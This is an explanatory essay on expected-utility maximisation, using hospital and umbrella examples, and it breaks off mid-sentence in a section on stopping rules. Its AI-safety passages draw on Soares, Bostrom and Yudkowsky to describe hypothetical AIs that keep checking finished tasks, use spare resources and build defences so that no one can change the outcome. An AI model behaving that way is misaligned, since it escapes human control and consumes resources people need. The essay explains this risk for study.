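# Expected-utility maximisation and why small improvements still count

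## Expected utility and what it means to maximise it

Expected-utility theory is an account of how to choose when the outcome of each option is uncertain. Its rule is to give every possible outcome a number for how good it is, weight each number by the probability of that outcome, and take the option with the highest total. In a 2017 talk at Google, Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the rule to explain why an enchanted broom running a program to fill one cauldron with water would keep looking for ways to be surer that the cauldron is full, even when it is already 99.9% sure. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies how to point advanced AI systems at the goals their operators intend, published an edited transcript of the talk as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

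Philosophers mostly treat the rule as normative: it concerns how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (choosing means to ends), though it faces four major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Economists have also used it to describe and predict what people actually choose, with less success. The broom is a simpler case than either because Soares stipulates its program, which calculates the expected score of each available action and outputs one that scores high.

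### Outcomes, lotteries and the formula

An outcome is a way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that can represent either an objective chance, as with a fair die, or the agent's own confidence, as with the 99.9% in the broom example. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Nearly every real option is a lottery in this sense, including leaving the house without an umbrella.

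The expected utility of an option *a* is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. The sign Σ means "add these up".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* uses an umbrella as an example. A walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, because it keeps the walker dry but is a nuisance to carry. Leaving it behind has a utility of 0 if it rains and the walker gets wet, and 10 if the walker stays dry with nothing to carry.

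| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of five, compared with four for leaving it, so the walker should take it, even though the best possible outcome requires leaving it behind.

Philosophers disagree about how to read "if the agent takes *a*" when the choice is evidence about facts the agent cannot influence. The dispute is central to some famous puzzles, but it makes no difference here. Because packing an umbrella is not evidence about the weather, the rival readings give the same expected utility.

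A maximiser is an agent that always takes an available option with the highest expected utility. No real program has time to evaluate every possible action, so MIRI writes the broom's rule as "sorta-argmax" ("argmax" is the mathematical term for the input that makes a function largest). The broom takes the best action it finds in the time it has. This is looser than strict maximisation, but it includes no instruction to stop at some level of success.

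### Money, utility and two senses of "marginal"

Until the eighteenth century, mathematicians valued a gamble by its expected winnings, which they calculated by multiplying each sum of money by its probability and adding the results. Bernoulli (1954) objected to this method in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738. In his example, a very poor man holds a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The expected winnings are 10,000 ducats, yet he would not be foolish to sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would be foolish to refuse it at that price. The gamble is the same for both men, so its worth to each must depend on something besides the money.

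Bernoulli proposed that a small gain in wealth adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Suppose two players each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair toss. Each will end with 50 or 150 ducats, so his expected wealth is the 100 he started with. His expected utility is ½ log 50 + ½ log 150 = log √(50 × 150), which is the utility of having about 86.6 ducats. Entering this fair game is therefore as bad for him as losing about 13 ducats. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, the same bet is as bad as losing only about 6.

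The same arithmetic justifies insurance. In another of Bernoulli's examples, a Petersburg merchant has goods at sea that will be worth 10,000 rubles if they arrive, but five ships in a hundred are lost. His expected loss is 500 rubles and insurance costs 800, so he should decline it if he wants to maximise expected money. To maximise expected utility, however, he should buy it unless he owns more than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo.

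Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal utility, where "marginal" means "of one more unit". In everyday use, a marginal improvement is just a slight one, such as a rise in the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.95%. The utility of one more unit can shrink as the amount of a good grows, but equal rises in the chance of a given prize add equal amounts of expected utility, whatever the utility function. Suppose a man has 100 ducats and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function, with natural logarithms. Winning 100 ducats adds 0.69 to his utility, and winning a second hundred adds only 0.41. If the prize is fixed at 100 ducats, each extra percentage point in his chance of winning adds 0.0069 to his expected utility, whether it takes him from 10% to 11% or from 98% to 99%.

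Each additional tenth of a percentage point in the probability of a full cauldron adds the same amount to the broom's expected utility. Going from 99.9% to 100% therefore counts as much as going from 0% to 0.1%, because these figures are probabilities that the cauldron is full, not measures of how full it is. The later tenths may take more effort or resources to gain, but that matters to the calculation only if the utility function includes them.

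### Where the utilities come from

Ranking the outcomes is not enough to determine the numbers in the umbrella table, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved this problem by using lotteries to measure those differences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller can have Bangkok for certain or enter a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility depends on the chance of Cardiff that would make the traveller indifferent between the two options. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. A chance of 1/10 would put Bangkok only a little above Amsterdam.

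This procedure takes for granted that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that one can derive this from four conditions on preferences, their axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
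- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers any gamble that offers some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

All four axioms are open to dispute. Transitivity has perhaps the most direct defence, the "money pump". An agent that will swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, will also pay a little to swap C back for A, so it ends up with A again and less money. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different in kind. It is hard to say, for example, whether two more people learning to read is better or worse than two more people living to sixty. Continuity conflicts with many people's feeling that no chance of death is small enough to accept for the sake of $10, although the same people would presumably cross a street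 to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has the best-known counterexamples, which are choices that many people make and do not regret when someone points out that they conflict with the axiom.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a finite number of outcomes, the proof goes roughly as follows. The best outcome is given a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By Continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Each prize in any lottery can then be replaced with its equivalent best-or-worst lottery, and by Independence the agent is indifferent to the replacement. The result is a lottery between only the best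 and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the expected utility of the original lottery. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, which again follows from Independence.

The theorem puts no limit on what an agent values. An agent can satisfy the axioms while caring about its own comfort, about strangers, or only about the water level in a cauldron. The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and it doesn't show that any particular person or machine does. Whether a given AI system satisfies them is an empirical question.

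The philosophers Hampton, Zynda, Meacham and Weisberg also argue that an agent may not calculate expected utilities even if it can be represented as maximising them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their objections in its entry on expected utility. The same preferences also fit a description on which the agent has incoherent beliefs and fails to maximise. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so the difference matters little for predicting what the agent will do, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to find a utility function inside a machine.

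Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assume that the probabilities in their lotteries are given, as in a casino, whereas the broom has to estimate how likely the cauldron is to be full. Leonard Savage removed this limitation in 1954 with a longer list of axioms, from which he derived both a utility function and a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs.

### A scale with no natural zero or unit

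The holiday scale ran from 0 to 1, but nothing required that. Put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok moves to 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The new numbers are four times the old ones plus one. In general, if U represents an agent's preferences, so does any function of the form

U′ = x · U + y, with x greater than 0.

Multiplying every utility by a positive number x and then adding a number y is called a positive affine transformation (some authors say "positive linear"). It cannot change any choice. Because the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, each option's expected utility also becomes x times its old value plus y, so the options keep their order. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but the warmer of two days has the higher temperature on both scales.

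Other changes can alter which choice is best, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. Suppose the walker's three outcomes have utilities of 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0. Being dry with an umbrella is still in the middle, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice changes because the middle outcome was halfway between the worst and the best and is now only a third of the way up. The walker should take the umbrella only if that fraction is at least 0.4, the chance of a dry walk without it. A utility function therefore represents the relative distances between outcomes as well as their order.

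It follows that no utility, and no difference between two utilities, is large or small in itself. A gain of 0.0005 on one scale is a gain of 500 on another that represents the same preferences. A gain is small only relative to some other difference that the same agent cares about. It can't be judged against another agent's utilities, because each agent's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

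The broom has the simplest utility function that can guide a choice at all. MIRI writes it as 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. For any 0–1 utility function of this kind, where 1 means that the task is done and 0 that it is not, the formula collapses:

EU(a) = P(success | a) × 1 + P(failure | a) × 0 = P(success | a)

When success is worth 1 and failure 0, expected utility is the probability of success. An agent that distinguishes only success from failure would behave the same if success were worth a million or a thousandth, so a programmer cannot restrain the broom by lowering the value of a full cauldron. The size of that value matters only when there is a third outcome, such as a full cauldron in a flooded workshop, whose utility must be set relative to the other two. Soares's function has no third outcome, so a broom that is 99.9% sure of success has an expected utility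 of 0.999 and can raise it only by making success more probable.

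## Why any improvement, however small, decides the choice

A hospital can treat an infection with either of two procedures. The old one cures 99.9% of patients and the new one cures 99.95%. They cost the same, take the same time and have the same side effects, and a patient whose treatment fails is equally badly off either way. If a cure has a utility of 1 and a failure 0, the old procedure has an expected utility of 0.999 and the new one 0.9995, so a maximiser picks the new one. It would still do so if the new procedure's expected utility were only 0.9990001, because its rule has no minimum margin.

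Raising a treatment's success rate by a twentieth of a percentage point, from 99.9% to 99.95%, halves the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 patients have the treatment, the expected number of failures falls from ten to five. The effect is larger when many steps must all succeed. A manufacturing process with 1,000 such steps, each independent of the others, works about 37% of the time if every step is 99.9% reliable (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368) and about 61% of the time if every step is 99.95% reliable (0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.606).

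These figures are good reasons to care about the new procedure, but a maximiser would make the same choice without them, even for a single patient with a mild infection.

### The comparison rule and the size of the stakes

It is easy to run together two reasons why a small improvement matters. One is the comparison rule. If s is the utility of a cure and f the utility of a failure, then

EU(new) − EU(old) = (0.9995 − 0.999) × (s − f) = 0.0005 × (s − f).

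The term s − f is the stakes, the difference in utility between success and failure. As long as a cure is better than a failure, the whole product is above zero, and when all else is equal, any difference above zero settles the choice. This holds whether the infection is fatal or would clear up by itself in a week.

The other reason is that a small probability multiplied by large stakes can be a large expected gain. This matters when the options also differ in other ways. Suppose the new procedure also leaves every patient with a sore arm for a day. The cure rates alone no longer determine which procedure has the higher expected utility. An extra 1-in-2,000 chance of a cure is probably worth a sore arm if the infection is fatal, but probably not if the treatment is for a wart. The next section works out how much an agent will give up for a gain, which depends on the stakes.

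Confusing the two reasons leads to mistakes about when a maximiser pursues tiny improvements and what it will sacrifice for them. A maximiser pursues them even when little is at stake, as the enchanted broom does in the trivial task of filling a cauldron. But it won't accept every sacrifice for a tiny improvement if its utility function counts the sacrifice and the stakes are modest.

### Small chances of large gains

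The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the argument from large stakes in *On expected utility, part 2*. His example is a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If every life counts equally, the gamble is worth ten lives in expectation, although it will fail 99 times in 100. Many people balk at an option they can predict will fail. Carlsmith offers three arguments for taking the gamble anyway.

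The coin-toss argument breaks the 1% chance into a series of larger ones. Suppose someone is indifferent between saving any number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or nobody. Seven such tosses in a row turn one certain life into a 0.78% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 offers more lives at better odds, so this person must prefer it to saving one life for certain. Carlsmith notes that the argument still works for a more cautious person who wants 2.6 times as many lives in return for each toss, but fails for someone who wants three times as many, since seven tosses would then require 2,187 lives.

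Carlsmith's second argument uses an urn of 100 numbered balls. The gamble saves all 1,000 people if ball 1 is drawn and nobody otherwise. Bob is one of the 1,000. Saving him on ball 2 instead of ball 1 is neither better nor worse, because the two balls are equally likely. The same goes for everyone else, so one can reassign people until each ball has ten. The gamble then saves ten people for certain, which is plainly better than saving one for certain.

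The last argument is from the point of view of the people in danger. If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option saves one at random, it gives each person a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each person a 1% chance, so all 1,000 would want the rescuer to take it.

The urn argument also works in reverse for the hospital. An extra 0.0005 chance of a cure for each of 10,000 patients has the same expected value as five certain cures. This assumes that cures add up, and Carlsmith acknowledges how much that assumption helps. Lives are a convenient unit, and nobody disputes the odds of coins and urns. His harder case is whether to miss an afternoon walk to guard a garden from deer that might come. The theory requires the answers to such questions to be consistent with one another, but it doesn't supply the value of the garden or the probability that deer will come.

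One reader replied to Carlsmith that people might feel drawn to the certain rescue because they doubt the odds. A rescuer needs clear and strong grounds to be 99.9% sure of saving someone, whereas a figure of 1% may be little more than a guess. This seems true of emergencies, but it is a reason to distrust the 1% estimate, and it doesn't apply when that estimate is reliable.

A more serious worry is that the coin tosses could continue past seven. If utility has no upper limit, a longer chain leads to fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough value beats the certainty of any modest value. Some theories, discussed in a later section, avoid this by discounting small probabilities. Fanaticism is a problem for the argument from large stakes because it involves giving up something modest and certain. This problem doesn't arise for the hospital, which gives up nothing by choosing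 the new procedure.

### A proof from Independence

The expected-utility formula directly implies that a maximiser prefers a higher chance of the better outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the formula from axioms, and the one that rules out ignoring small improvements is Independence. Under Independence, replacing a worse prize with a better one improves any gamble.

The lottery pA + (1−p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. If an agent prefers A to B, and p is greater than q, then it prefers pA + (1−p)B to qA + (1−q)B. Economists call this claim monotonicity, and its proof has three steps.

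1. Let r = (p−q)/(1−q). The p-lottery is then the same as qA + (1−q)[rA + (1−r)B]. The total chance of A in this longer expression is q + (1−q)r = q + (p−q) = p, as it should be.
2. The agent prefers A to B. By Independence it prefers rA + (1−r)B to rB + (1−r)B, which is just B.
3. Now give each of those two options a probability of 1−q, with A filling the remaining q. By Independence again, the agent prefers qA + (1−q)[rA + (1−r)B] to qA + (1−q)B. The first of these is the p-lottery and the second is the q-lottery.

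For the hospital, A is a cure, B is a failure, p is 0.9995 and q is 0.999, so r is 0.0005/0.001, or one half. The new procedure is equivalent to the old one with a coin toss added. Whenever the old procedure fails, someone tosses a fair coin, and the patient recovers if it lands heads. Only one patient in a thousand needs the toss, but it gives that patient an even chance of recovery instead of none. Anyone who would want the toss after a failure has a reason to prefer the new procedure from the start.

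Dean's lecture proofs in microeconomics, *Risk and Uncertainty*, also apply Independence twice but build the worse lottery out of the better one. In this version, the old procedure is equivalent to the new one with a 1-in-1,999 chance that somebody cancels it and leaves the patient to certain failure.

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, also checked the result by writing out the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They prove that if an agent prefers A to B, it prefers one mixture of the two to another if and only if the first has the higher probability of A. They trace this lemma to the step that von Neumann and Morgenstern labelled A:A, and they prove it before adding Continuity to their assumptions, so giving up Continuity would still not let an agent ignore small improvements.

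That leaves Independence and the rewriting in step 1. The rewriting assumes that an agent cares only about the overall chance of each outcome, not about whether the chance comes in one stage or two. A gambler who enjoys suspense may care about the number of stages. So may a mountaineer who prefers life to death but chooses a climb with some risk over a safe walk. The usual reply is that surviving a dangerous climb and surviving a walk are different outcomes to the mountaineer, so the case doesn't compare two chances of the same prize. This reply seems fair, as long as nobody uses it to explain away every choice that conflicts with the theory.

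Rejecting Independence may not help either. The well-known counterexamples to it involve three possible prizes, and a person who makes the choices in those examples can still always prefer the higher chance of the better of two prizes. This proof derives monotonicity from Independence, but monotonicity is the more secure of the two, and a theory can keep it while dropping Independence.

### No unit of smallness

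Utility has no natural unit, so a fixed threshold can't show that an improvement is negligible, because whether the improvement falls below it depends on the scale chosen. An agent told to ignore any difference in expected utility below 0.001 would be indifferent on the 0–1 scale, where the new procedure is better by 0.0005. The same agent would choose the new procedure if the hospital assigned a cure 2,000 instead of 1, since the difference would then be 1.

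Ratios between differences in utility stay the same when the scale changes, as Carlsmith points out, so an agent could use a relative cut-off and ignore any difference smaller than some fraction of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. This rule is meaningful, but it makes a choice depend on outcomes that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the fraction is 1 in 10,000. If the only outcomes considered are cures and failures, the advantage of the new procedure is 5 in 10,000 of the gap, so it counts. Now suppose the agent also considers a fire at the hospital, which is equally likely whichever procedure the doctors use and so bad that it makes the gap ten times as wide. The cut-off also becomes ten times as large, so the agent now ignores the advantage of the new procedure.

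A designer could avoid this by setting the cut-off in terms of one particular gap, such as the stakes of a single treatment. The agent would then ignore any difference in the chance of a cure smaller than, say, a tenth of a percentage point. This is probably the most sensible version of the idea, and it is clear enough to test.

### What goes wrong with a cut-off

Suppose an agent must choose among three procedures with cure rates of 99.95%, 99.90% and 99.85%, and it ignores differences of less than a tenth of a percentage point. It is indifferent between the best and the middle one, and between the middle one and the worst. But the best and the worst differ by a full tenth of a point, so it prefers the best to the worst, which means its indifference is not transitive.

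The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave this pattern its standard treatment in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). He describes someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. One can prepare 401 cups that run from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the last. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

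Luce called such a pattern of preference a semiorder. In its simplest form, an agent prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that registers. Luce allowed δ to vary with the level of utility. Ordinary utility theory is the special case in which δ is zero. A δ above zero would even supply the missing unit of smallness, and in 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed to use it as a unit for comparing one person's utility with another's.

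If an agent's preferences form a semiorder and it prefers x to y and y to z, then it also prefers x to z, because the two margins add up. Problems arise over a sequence of choices when no single margin reaches δ. Suppose the agent starts with the 99.95% procedure and is offered a series of swaps, each lowering the cure rate by 0.05 percentage points. It is indifferent to each swap, so its preferences allow it to accept them all.

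| Swaps accepted | Chance of a cure | Expected failures per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 5 |
| 1 | 99.90% | 10 |
| 2 | 99.85% | 15 |
| 20 | 98.95% | 105 |
| 200 | 89.95% | 1,005 |
| 1,999 | 0% | 10,000 |

The agent would refuse to go from 99.95% to 98.95% in one step, because the loss is ten times its cut-off. But it may accept the same loss in twenty steps if each one falls below the cut-off. It would then pay a noticeable amount to return to 99.95%, ending up where it started but with less money.

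Because indifference permits a swap without requiring one, the agent could keep what it has unless something is noticeably better. This policy protects it from a series of small losses, but also makes it refuse small gains that would add up. Suppose every step in the 1,000-step manufacturing process is 99.9% reliable, and an engineer can upgrade the steps to 99.95% one at a time, for free. The first upgrade raises the chance that the whole process works by about 0.02 percentage points, and the last raises it by about 0.03. Every upgrade falls below the cut-off, so an agent that stays put when indifferent will turn down all 1,000 and keep its 37% chance of success. If the engineer offers the same upgrades as a single package, the agent will accept and get 61%, so its chance of success depends on how someone else has divided up the offer.

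The agent could also keep a running total of its losses since the start and refuse further swaps once the total reaches the cut-off. This stops the losses from growing, but it makes the agent's choice between two procedures depend on its history. An agent that started at 99.95% and has fallen to 99.90% will refuse to go to 99.85%, while one that started at 99.90% will accept. Some people may find this tolerable, since humans often judge outcomes relative to where they started. But a ranking of outcomes can't represent such an agent, because two agents with the same options and tastes choose differently.

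It is debatable how much these patterns count against the agent's rationality. The classic money pump, in which an agent pays to trade its way back to the option it started with, applies to agents whose strict preferences form a cycle, and a semiorder contains no such cycle. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, makes this point about intransitive preferences in general, and adds that philosophers have disputed both steps of the classic argument, that such agents are open to exploitation and that exploitation would show them to be irrational. In Mongin's view, the most interesting attempt to cover the remaining cases is by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who in 2010 replaced the three options with three lotteries.

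In Gustafsson's construction for the three procedures, a chance event has three equally likely results, and each lottery assigns a procedure to each result.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | 99.95% | 99.90% | 99.85% |
| Lottery Y | 99.90% | 99.85% | 99.95% |
| Lottery Z | 99.85% | 99.95% | 99.90% |

Y and X differ by only 0.05 points on results 1 and 2, so the agent is indifferent between them there. On result 3, Y is better by 0.1 points. Y therefore seems at least as good as X on every result and better on one, which is a standard reason to prefer it. But by the same reasoning, Z is better than Y, and X is better than Z. The agent's strict preferences now form a cycle, so the classic money pump applies.

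The construction works against an agent that rounds small differences to zero separately for each result. An agent that applies its cut-off only to the overall chance of a cure can avoid the problem, because that chance is 99.90% in all three lotteries. It can say that Y is no better than X, because the two losses of 0.05 points cancel the gain of 0.1. This is a good answer, but it requires the agent to add up differences that it claims to treat as zero.

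Even this more careful agent has trouble with the coin toss from the monotonicity proof. Before the treatment, it doesn't care whether a patient whose treatment fails gets a coin toss for recovery, because the toss adds only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a cure. After the old procedure has failed, the same toss adds 50 percentage points, and the agent wants it badly. The agent knew beforehand that it would want the toss if the procedure failed, and arranging it in advance would have had no downside.

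### Agents that cannot tell the difference

The natural defence of a cut-off is that real agents can't discriminate so finely. In *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, Jamison and Lau (1973) observe that the usual economic assumptions about preference imply that people have "a virtually perfect discriminating power". Nobody does, and a semiorder probably describes human shoppers or coffee drinkers more accurately.

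The hospital's doctors are in a similar position. If 10,000 patients have each procedure, the old one will, by luck, have no more failures than the new one about 12% of the time. Clinical trials are usually designed to have a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To meet that standard, the hospital would need about 47,000 patients for each procedure.

But a doctor who hasn't seen such a trial has different probabilities, so she isn't ignoring a known difference. Suppose her evidence makes the new procedure equally likely to be 0.05 percentage points better or worse than the old one. Then her probability of a cure is 99.9% for both, the expected utilities are equal, and the theory allows either choice. Suppose instead that she is 60% confident that the new procedure cures 99.95% of patients, and otherwise expects it to do as well as the old one. Her probability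 of a cure with the new procedure is then 0.6 × 0.9995 + 0.4 × 0.999 = 0.9993, and if she is a maximiser she will use it. Weak evidence shrinks the difference between the two estimates, but gives her no reason to disregard the difference that remains.

An agent can also know about differences it can't perceive. The coffee drinker can't taste a hundredth of a cube of sugar, but she can read the amount on a label. If she knows that each of twenty swaps loses her 0.05 points, she can calculate that all twenty will lose her one point, even if she feels none of the individual losses. A computer program can make much finer comparisons. In the standard 64-bit floating-point format, it can distinguish numbers just below 1 that differ by about one part in 10^16. The errors in its estimates will nearly always be far larger than that.

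Errors of that kind make a choice less reliable, but they don't create a cut-off below which improvements stop counting. Suppose a program estimates each cure rate with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, twice the true difference between the procedures. If it picks the procedure with the higher estimate, it will pick the new one about 64% of the time. With errors half as large, it will do so about 76% of the time. The small improvement no longer decides every choice, but it still makes the new procedure the more likely pick each time, so over many choices the program will tend to pick it more often than the old one.

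The strongest argument for a cut-off is that fine comparisons take time and effort that an agent could spend on something better. A maximiser whose utility function accounts for that time and effort can agree, and may adopt a cut-off as a habit. But it would drop the habit wherever it expected the small differences to matter more in total than the effort saved.

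## Why a finished task still leaves something to gain, and when a maximiser stops

A maximiser that has filled a cauldron still has to choose between stopping and doing something more. It stops only if no other action has a higher expected utility. With a 0–1 utility function, any action that makes success more likely has a higher expected utility than stopping. After a task appears complete, there may still be some probability that it is not complete or will not stay so, which is called residual doubt. If the agent can do something to reduce that doubt, it still has something to gain.

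Most machines do not choose between stopping and continuing. A washing machine stops when its timer runs out, because its program does not compare stopping with running another rinse. An agent can find that stopping is the worse option only if it makes that comparison.

### A cauldron, a car and a million paperclips

In the talk MIRI published, Soares gives two reasons why the broom might fetch more water after the cauldron looks full. The cauldron may have a leak, or "full" may mean that the water has to stand slightly above the brim. The first reason involves uncertainty about the future, and the second about what the goal means. An agent can also be uncertain about the present, since the broom might have filled the wrong cauldron.

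Suppose the broom puts the chance of a leak at 4 in 10,000, the chance that the water must stand above the brim to count as full at 5 in 10,000, and the chance that it has the wrong cauldron at 1 in 10,000. If no two of these problems occur together, the chance that the task has failed is 1 in 1,000. One more pail would raise the water above the brim and make up for, say, half of the possible leaks, so the chance of success would rise from 0.999 to 0.9997. Extra water has no utility in itself, so the broom pours it only because it makes the cauldron more likely to count as full.

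Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives the example of an AI tasked with painting one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing in itself. But a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance, and painting a second car is an easy way to improve the odds. If each paint job has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that both go wrong is one in a million.

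Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI wants a particular car to be red. It spends spare energy on making extra sure the car is red, and on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. The defences make sense only if the goal is for the car to stay red. If the goal were for the car to be red at noon on Friday, painting it blue on Saturday wouldn't affect the goal.

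In the best-known version of the argument, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to test repeatedly whether they meet the specification. The benefits would diminish steeply, but the agent would continue "so long as there were no alternative action with a higher expected utility". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raises the number to a million and adds that the AI might have hallucinated the paperclips or have false memories of making them. John Danaher, who summarised the book's argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Bostrom's reason, which is that whether the AI has reached its goal is an empirical question and the AI has only uncertain perceptual evidence about it.

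The wording of the order affects what the agent does about its doubt. An agent told to make at least a million paperclips can make some spares, but one told to make exactly a million has to recount, because a spare would spoil the result. Danaher also considers an order for any number from 800,000 to 1.5 million. An agent that aimed for the middle of this range could miscount by thousands without failing, so it would have little reason to recount. But the range would not help if the paperclips were a hallucination, so Bostrom thinks ranges do not solve the problem.

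### Why the probability never reaches 1

Bayesian agents represent their beliefs as probabilities and revise them when they get new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard way to do this in two main steps. The agent first gives a probability of zero to every possibility incompatible with the evidence. It then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again add up to 1.

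An agent can assign zero probability to failure only if its evidence rules out every way of failing. A camera image of a million paperclips doesn't do this, because a faulty camera could produce the same image. The agent may be certain that it received the image and still be unsure whether the paperclips exist.

A good test shrinks the doubt without removing it. The odds of failure after a passed test are the old odds multiplied by

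P(pass | failure) / P(pass | success).

Suppose a test passes every good batch of paperclips and one bad batch in 100. If the odds that a batch is bad were 1 to 999, a pass would lower them to 1 to 99,900. Ten independent passes would lower them to about 1 to 10^23, which is still above zero.

An agent that starts by assigning an event a probability of exactly zero has the opposite problem, because no evidence can raise it. *JFK was not assassinated: prior probability zero events* describes an agent that assigns zero probability to the assassination of President Kennedy. If it had been in charge of his security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service agents home, and after the shooting it would have dismissed the films as fake. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically true or false. He named this Cromwell's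 rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would leave perhaps one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, so that astronauts who brought back samples of the cheese could change his mind.

Philosophers call a related principle regularity. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) defines an agent's beliefs as regular if they give a probability above zero to every proposition that is true in some possible world. Philosophers dispute which worlds count as possible. A common argument for regularity appeals to betting. If an agent is completely certain that the cauldron is full, it should see nothing wrong with a bet that wins nothing if the cauldron is full and loses everything if it is not.

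Regularity is hard to maintain when there are infinitely many possibilities. If a spinner is equally likely to stop at any point on a circle, the probability of each exact point must be zero, yet the spinner will stop at one of them. A popular remedy is to replace the real numbers with a richer system that includes infinitely small ones. Easwaran argues in *Regularity and hyperreal credences* that this remedy rests on two mistakes. Earman finds in *Believing the Unbelievable* that the standard rules for updating break down for events of probability zero, and that none of the proposed repairs is satisfactory in the long run.

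The case for endless checking doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because leaks and faulty cameras are ordinary events, and any sensible agent gives them some probability. A designer could build a broom that becomes certain the cauldron is full as soon as its sensor reads "full". This broom would stop, but it would also do nothing if it later saw water pouring out through a hole, because it would still be certain that the cauldron was full.

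### Why a ceiling on utility does not help

The broom's utility function is already bounded, meaning it has a highest possible value that no outcome exceeds, so we can't blame the broom's behaviour on a goal with no upper limit or fix it by adding one. As MIRI points out, the broom doesn't score a point for every bucket, and no outcome is worth more than 1. The limit applies to the utility of outcomes, but the broom is choosing between lotteries. A lottery reaches the limit only if it has a 100% chance of the best outcome, and no evidence from a sensor can provide that certainty.

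A ceiling on utility limits how much the agent can still gain. If the remaining chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 and success is worth 1 more unit of utility than failure, all further precautions together can add at most 0.001 to expected utility. An agent that scored a point for every bucket would have no such limit. The ceiling therefore doesn't deter the agent from precautions that have no downside, but those with a downside soon stop being worth taking.

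An agent with several goals may be able to satisfy some of them fully but not others. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a diver's wish for oxygen, which goes away once there is enough, with the wish to make the world better, which may never go away. Someone with both wishes is never fully satisfied. They argue that an AI with many goals would be in the same position if there were even one goal it could never be certain of having achieved.

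### The stopping rule

Most actions cost something. If a further step raises the probability of success by Δp, the stakes are s − f as before, and the step costs c in utility, a maximiser takes the step only if

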